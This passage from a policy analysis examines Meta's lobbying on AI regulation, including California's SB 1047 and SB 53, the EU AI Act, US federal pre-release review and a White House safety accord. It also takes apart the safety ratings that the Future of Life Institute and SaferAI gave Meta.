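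Opposition to the bill was broad. Google and Microsoft also sent critical letters, and Ghaffary (2024) reported that OpenAI, the startup incubator Y Combinator and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz all had registered lobbyists working on the bill. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft sold access to hosted models, so they were not simply defending Meta's practice of releasing model weights. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) asked Wiener to change the bill so that it "does not harm the open-source community". EleutherAI is a nonprofit research group, so the concern about open weights was not just a pretext for protecting large companies' interests.

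Meta's conduct gave at least one politician an argument. In a letter to Wiener that House Science Committee Democrats published in August, Representative Zoe Lofgren cited Meta's recent decision not to release in Europe its advanced multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. She blamed Europe's precautionary rules for that decision. Eight days later, she and seven other House Democrats from California urged Newsom to veto the bill if it passed. This is a documented form of influence, although Lofgren had other reasons and the letter doesn't show that Meta asked her to intervene.

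### Newsom's reasons and the law that followed

The legislature passed SB 1047 at the end of August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objects that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that this could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objects that its rules did not depend on whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions. He never mentions open source or open weights.

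Newsom's first reason hardly helps Meta, since a law that addressed it would cover more models. His second is closer to the argument in NetChoice's letter that lawmakers should regulate misuse, not development. He also worried about holding back innovation, and opened by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. The industry's campaign probably made a veto easier, but his message doesn't link the decision to Meta.

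Newsom rejected the view that there was no problem to solve, and a year later he signed a narrower bill by Wiener, SB 53. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) calls it a "very light-touch approach". The bill requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report on each new frontier model and disclose serious incidents, but it imposes no shutdown duty or general duty of care. During its passage, lawmakers removed independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, changes the committee says were meant to address opponents' concerns. The committee lists trade associations including the Chamber of Progress and TechNet among the opponents, and Anthropic as a supporter.

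Meta called SB 53 a positive step after Newsom signed it. This counts against the claim that Meta opposes every rule, since SB 53 applies to both open-weight and hosted models. But the law lacked the liability that Meta had fought the year before.

### Europe's exemption and the code of practice

The EU's AI Act exempts developers of open-source models from preparing certain technical documents for regulators and for companies that build on the models. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. As Constantin points out, the exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, the Act's term for possible large-scale harm from the most capable models. The largest Llama 3.1 model exceeded the Act's threshold for presuming such risk, 10<sup>25</sup> training operations, which is a tenth of California's threshold.

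The exemption is therefore of little use to Meta for its frontier models. Its newest large release, Muse Spark Open, may not count as open source, because its licence requires some users to negotiate separate commercial terms, and the European Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude such licences. Hugging Face, the code-hosting company GitHub and Creative Commons, among others, had asked for relief for open-source developers in 2023, while the French startup Mistral and several governments pressed for lighter rules on general-purpose models. Meta also wanted light rules, and it declares spending about €10 million a year on lobbying in Brussels across all subjects. But because so many others sought lighter treatment, the exemption is weak evidence of Meta's own influence.

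Meta was more isolated in July 2025, when it refused to sign the code of practice, a voluntary document that explains how developers can comply with the Act. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, said that the code created "legal uncertainties for model developers" and went far beyond the Act. He expected the code to hold back frontier AI in Europe and the businesses that build on it, and noted that more than 40 European companies had asked the Commission to delay the rules.

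OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the code. Mistral publishes weights itself, so at least one developer of open-weight models evidently found the code acceptable. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Kaplan's objections concerned regulation of frontier AI in general, and he did not base them on openness. Meta's refusal to sign did not weaken the rules much. The code did not change, and the Act still binds Meta, which must show compliance another way.

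### Washington, the states and election money

Meta got most of what it wanted on open weights from the Biden administration. In a July 2024 report, the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) found too little evidence to justify restricting them at that time, or to rule out restrictions permanently. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew.

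Meta had argued for openness in the NTIA's consultation, which drew more than 300 comments, including some from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. The NTIA relied heavily on marginal risk, the standard Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues set out for open models a few months before. The outcome suited Meta, but independent researchers had supplied a good argument for it, and the NTIA did not accept that open release would always be safe.

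In 2025 Meta put $45 million into the American Technology Excellence Project, which supports state candidates who favour AI development, and announced a separate committee for California with about $20 million. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta planned to spend $65 million on state races that year. Others were spending on a similar scale. Leading the Future, a group backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had more than $100 million, and Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI safeguards.

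Meta committed this money a year after the veto of SB 1047, so it cannot explain the veto. The filings list how much Meta gave and to which committees, but they cannot show that the money changed a legislator's vote or kept one from writing a bill for fear of being targeted in the next campaign. The second effect is plausible and would leave little trace.

Meta says it is spending the money because a patchwork of inconsistent state rules threatens American innovation and investment. It has also wanted federal law to override state law. The Financial Times reported in June 2025 that lobbyists for Meta, Amazon, Google and Microsoft were urging the Senate to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure from a budget bill. One national standard would be simpler to follow, especially for a small company, but the proposal would have blocked state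 laws without replacing them with a federal safety law. It would also have covered hosted models, so Meta's position here goes beyond defending open weights.

### The dispute over federal review

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before trusted partners received them. The order gave the government no power to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Three weeks later the New York Times reported that officials were emailing Meta to press it to take part. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI*, described Meta as the only major American developer that had not agreed, but cautioned that Meta had not publicly confirmed the emails' contents. OpenAI and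 Anthropic were already working with the government on such tests, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to early access in May.

If the report is right, this is the clearest case of Meta resisting oversight that its rivals accepted. Open weights do not explain the resistance, because Meta's frontier model at the time, Muse Spark, was closed.

In the August essay that Meta published, Zuckerberg proposed that labs give the government early access to intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training, and lend it technical staff. But he opposed "a rigid process and review timeline", and he warned that delaying American releases "even by a month", almost exactly the time the June order allowed, could let foreign models get ahead.

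Early checkpoints would improve cyber defence, but they are a poor substitute for testing the final version, because later training can add abilities and change how well safeguards work. This matters most for open weights, because a release can't be reversed if a later test finds a problem. Zuckerberg accepts that labs should sometimes take more time over new risks when America has a comfortable lead, but his proposal doesn't say who would decide that the lead was big enough.

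He also asked for looser rules on training data and the freedom to use other models' outputs for distillation. He argued that American labs face restrictions that foreign labs do not, and that developers should be able to learn from anything they can observe. Meta doesn't fully follow this principle, because the licence for Muse Spark Open puts conditions on the model's outputs. The principle would also help Chinese developers learn from American models. The month before, Meta had signed an open letter supporting open-weight AI. *Meta pushes for looser AI rules as it launches smaller, customizable model* (Wilson, 2026) reports that Microsoft, the software company Palantir and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, also signed it.

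Meta's most persistent reply to its critics is competition with China, and some evidence bears on that argument. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor who co-founded the AI company Databricks, predicted in 2024 that if SB 1047 passed, foreign open-source models, probably Chinese, would overtake American ones within a year. California did not enact the bill, and Chinese open-source models overtook American ones anyway, though the law might have widened the gap. Meta kept its best model closed for part of 2026, although no law required it to.

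### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Meta joined Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX in an accord with the Trump administration. The news site Semafor called the accord "nonbinding", according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December to set deadlines. By 31 December each company will form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, according to the Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies are also to announce by then a process for checking that models do not enter computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and an independent committee of each company's board will "aim" to meet by that date to review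 compliance.

Meta has thus accepted some outside scrutiny, on the same terms as its rivals. Under these commitments Meta hires the auditor, whereas in the federal reviews it reportedly resisted in June, a government agency would have tested models before release. The board committees resemble the oversight by independent directors that Zuckerberg recommended to the whole industry in August. This may reflect his influence, but such committees are common in corporate governance, and the White House has not said where the idea came from.

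SB 1047 would have required yearly outside audits of covered models starting in January 2026. Developers would have had to publish a redacted version of each auditor's report and show the attorney general the full one on request. Meta has now promised to hire an auditor about a year after those audits would have begun, but the promise is part of a nonbinding accord, so nobody can fine Meta for missing the date.

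## Meta's low safety ratings and what they show

Two nonprofits grade AI companies on safety, and both have given Meta low marks. The Future of Life Institute, whose president answered Zuckerberg's August essay, publishes an index covering most of what a company does about safety. SaferAI scores only companies' published safety frameworks. Both rely heavily on what companies choose to publish, so a low mark can mean poor practice, poor disclosure or both.

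### How the index works

Experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains for the fourth edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). An indicator is one specific thing to check, such as whether a company pays outsiders to report flaws or publishes its whistleblowing policy. The institute's staff gathered evidence from model reports, research papers, policy documents and the news, and sent each company a 35-question survey. They stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026.

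Seven outside experts then graded the companies, each in the domains they knew best, and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain scores. It uses the American scale, on which an A is worth 4.0 and an F 0. A score from 1.3 up to 1.7 is a D+, and anything below 0.7 is an F.

| Edition | Indicators | Meta's grade | Score | Rank |
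|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 42 | F | 0.65 | 6th of 6 |
| Summer 2025 | 33 | D | 1.06 | 5th of 7 |
| Winter 2025 | 35 | D | 1.10 | 6th of 8 |
| Summer 2026 | 37 | D+ | 1.32 | 4th of 9 |

Tom's Guide reported the first result under the headline *Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard*, but that result came two months before Meta's first safety framework. Low grades are also normal in this index. No company has scored above a C+ in the last three editions, and Kulp noted in *It's 'kind of jarring'* (2025) that few grades in the winter edition were above a C.

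Meta would have climbed from sixth to fourth even if its score had stayed at 1.10, because the two companies just ahead of it fell behind. xAI and the Chinese company Z.ai narrowly beat Meta in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), but by summer 2026 their scores had dropped to 0.65 and 0.88. Google DeepMind, in third place, had 2.01.

### The panel's reasons

| Domain | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Main reasons for the 2026 grade |
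|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | D | D+ | More internal and external testing, but none for manipulation |
| Current harms | D+ | D− | Child safety failures and sexual companion chatbots |
| Safety frameworks | D+ | C− | Strong threat modelling, but undisclosed thresholds and no board power over releases |
| Existential safety | F | F | Some new engagement with frontier risks, but no credible plan |
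| Governance and accountability | D | D+ | A reasonable whistleblowing policy, undercut by suppression of dissent |
| Information sharing | D− | D+ | A changed attitude to risk under new leadership, but weak disclosure and hostility to safety regulation |

The clearest reason the framework grade rose was new content, in which reviewers credited Meta with working out in more detail how someone could use a model to cause severe harm. The grade rose even though reviewers also found that Meta, like Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had retreated from its commitment to pause development, one of the most important points in the framework.

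Reviewers also thought the framework was inadequate on chemical and biological risks. Meta's April report on Muse Spark has 19 pages on those risks, so the complaint can't be about a lack of testing.

The low mark for current harms has little to do with frontier AI. One reviewer cited a New Mexico case in which a jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million after finding that it had misled consumers about the safety of its platforms and endangered children. The state had also alleged that Zuckerberg personally approved giving minors access to romantic and sexual chatbots. A Meta spokesman called that account inaccurate and based on cherry-picked documents. These are serious matters, but they concern social media and hosted chatbots, not the release of model weights.

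The governance criticism is more relevant. The panel found that Meta had enforced a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that forbids the signer from criticising the company. Outsiders cannot see whether Meta follows its own framework, so they depend on current and former employees to report violations.

Six of the nine companies got an F for existential safety, and the best grade was a D+, so this category does little to distinguish Meta from its rivals.

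### What SaferAI measures

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company gets between 0 and 100 per cent on each criterion. "We will" earns more than "we may consider". The criteria fall into four equally weighted parts:

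- identifying risks;
- analysing them, which includes deciding how much risk is acceptable;
- treating them, through safeguards and monitoring;
- governance, meaning who decides and who checks the decision.

The researchers score whether a commitment is in the document, not whether it is well designed, and they cannot tell whether the company keeps it. A company will therefore score poorly if it has good private practices but writes down few commitments, and it may score well even if it breaks the promises it makes.

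SaferAI's ratings of Meta cover different documents. In October 2024 it called Meta's risk management "very weak". That round covered all of each company's public documents, and Meta did not yet have a framework. In July 2025 SaferAI gave version 1.1 of Meta's framework 22 per cent, two points more than Google DeepMind's. Meta scored 21 per cent in the paper, which the researchers revised in March 2026. That score is also for version 1.1, since Meta did not publish version 2 until April.

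The July 2025 score is worth taking apart. SaferAI's scoring sheets, which the Future of Life Institute (2025) published with that summer's index, give Meta 33 per cent for identifying risks, 36 per cent for analysing them and 15 per cent for governance. The remaining part, treating risks, follows from the total:

(33 + 36 + 15 + *x*) ÷ 4 = 22, so *x* = 88 − 84 = 4 per cent.

SaferAI rounded the total, so the true figure could be from about 2 to 6 per cent. The same calculation gives about 16 per cent for Google DeepMind, which scored 17, 31 and 16 per cent on the other parts. Meta scored higher overall because it described the dangers better, although it committed to far less on safeguards. Critics of open weights worry mainly about safeguards, so for them that ranking is nearly the wrong way round.

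In the paper, Meta's scores for the four parts are 23, 27, 20 and 15 per cent. Its mark for identifying risks had fallen by 10 points and its mark for treating them had risen by about 16, although Meta had not changed its framework. SaferAI had revised some criteria and become stricter on some points. In July 2025, according to a sheet from the Future of Life Institute, Meta earned 90 per cent for its policy of halting development when safeguards fall short. Stelling and colleagues gave the same policy 50 per cent, objecting that it applied only to a model that would "uniquely enable" an attack. Meta's one-point lead over Google DeepMind in the paper is not meaningful, because scores for an unchanged text can vary by 10 points or more.

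Meta's score of 21 per cent is above the median of 18 per cent and ranks fourth. Anthropic leads with 34 per cent. Third place went to G42, an Emirati company, and the researchers disclose that SaferAI helped to write G42's framework. They estimate that a company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would score 51 per cent.

### Whether open release lowers the scores

Meta could object that raters are penalizing it for openness, and in 2025 this was partly true. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) urged Meta to invest in "tamper-resistant safeguards for open-weight models", and one of the index's 33 indicators was whether a company stops people from removing safeguards by fine-tuning.

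The 2026 grades are hard to explain this way. Meta's best model at the time, Muse Spark, was closed, and the Future of Life Institute recorded its weights as protected, like those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Yet Meta's grade for current harms, the domain that contains the fine-tuning indicator, fell from D+ to D−. Z.ai, which had released its frontier model's weights without tamper-resistant safeguards, got a C− in the same domain.

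Closing the model may even have hurt Meta's rating. The panel had no results for Muse Spark on any of the four sets of safety benchmarks it used, probably because few outsiders could run the model except in Meta's own apps. If the weights had been downloadable, researchers could have run the tests themselves. The institute's staff also made a mistake in Meta's favour when they recorded, in the evidence on privacy, that users could host Meta's frontier model on their own machines, which was untrue in June 2026.

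SaferAI has no criterion against open release, but some of its criteria suit hosted models better. A company gets credit for promising to monitor use and restrict access, neither of which it can do for copies on other people's computers. Meta could still have earned these marks by specifying controls for the models it keeps closed. Meta scored only 10 per cent for describing its security measures. Stelling and colleagues also found that Meta promised to stress-test safeguards only for "models that are not being considered for external release". The lack of such a promise for models it might release matters more with open weights than with hosted models, because the developer can't repair a weak safeguard after release.

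### How independent the ratings are

The two ratings overlap. SaferAI analyzed the frameworks for the summer 2025 index. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute reused SaferAI's criteria and evidence but left the grading to its own panel. Citing both ratings as separate proof that Meta's framework is weak therefore partly counts the same work twice.

The overlap does not explain Meta's low overall grade, though. Safety frameworks are one domain of six, and Meta's best. Without that domain, its 2026 average would have been about 1.2, a D instead of a D+. SaferAI rates Meta level with Google DeepMind, while the index places it far behind. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to their focus on written commitments, whereas other raters also consider safety research and model reports. Meta seems to do better on its written commitments than on its wider record. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard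 by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5.

The institute's campaigning is a fair reason for some caution about the grades. It wants governments to pause advanced AI development. Outsiders do the grading, but the institute picks them, chooses the indicators and assembles the evidence. One indicator is whether a company endorsed the October 2025 statement the institute organised, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence. Another is the company's record on AI safety regulation, so Meta's lobbying can directly lower its safety grade.

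Some panellists are also campaigners. Sneha Revanur founded Encode, the youth group that backed SB 1047. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, called companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous" in a comment that the Future of Life Institute published with the grades. Others, such as Sharon Li of the University of Wisconsin-Madison, are mainly technical researchers. Because the institute keeps individual grades confidential, outsiders cannot check whether the campaigners graded Meta more harshly than the other panellists did.

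This probably affects how harsh the grades are overall more than it affects Meta's rank. The most contestable domain is existential safety, which the institute says leading governance frameworks do not explicitly cover. Without it, Meta's average would be between 1.4 and 1.6, still a D+ and well behind Google DeepMind's. A panel that simply disliked companies building powerful AI would also be unlikely to put Anthropic and OpenAI at the top.

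The trend over the last two editions is more reliable than the trend over all four, because the indicators, the companies and the panel all changed between December 2024 and summer 2026. Between winter 2025 and summer 2026, the institute kept its 35 existing indicators and added two to the current harms domain, on major safety incidents and military use. Meta's grade fell only in that domain. It rose in four of the five domains where the indicators stayed the same, so the new indicators cannot explain Meta's improvement and may have hidden some of it. However, one new panellist joined, and a rise of 0.22 is small enough for a few reviewers' judgements to matter.

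### Meta's response and what has changed since

There is no record of Meta publicly replying to either organisation's ratings. It did return the institute's 2026 survey, as did Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Z.ai. Cooperation can raise a company's grade without making its models safer, because returning the survey is one of the indicators and the answers can give reviewers evidence that the company does not publish.

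The panel saw Meta's main documents, the first Muse Spark safety report and version 2 of the framework, in time to consider them in its ratings. Meta called version 2 "significantly updated and more rigorous".

Several later developments bear on the panel's criticisms, and the next edition could reflect them:

- **Board oversight.** The panel objected that Meta's board had no power over releases, and in July 2025 SaferAI's governance sheet, also published by the Future of Life Institute, gave Meta zero for board oversight. The review by independent directors that Zuckerberg announced in August would meet most of this objection, if Meta follows through.
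- **Audits.** The panel recommended a way of auditing the framework. Whether the outside auditor that Meta promised under the White House accord meets this recommendation depends on what the auditor may examine and publish.
- **Incidents.** The model breach that Meta disclosed in August could count against it under the new incidents indicator.
- **Open weights.** Muse Spark Open lets outsiders run the missing benchmarks, but it also lets them remove safeguards. The panel will have to decide whether to grade that model or Muse Wonder, which is stronger and closed.

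None of these changes addresses the panel's complaint about dissent. Directors and auditors get much of their information from staff, and staff who expect Meta to enforce a non-disparagement agreement have a reason to keep quiet.
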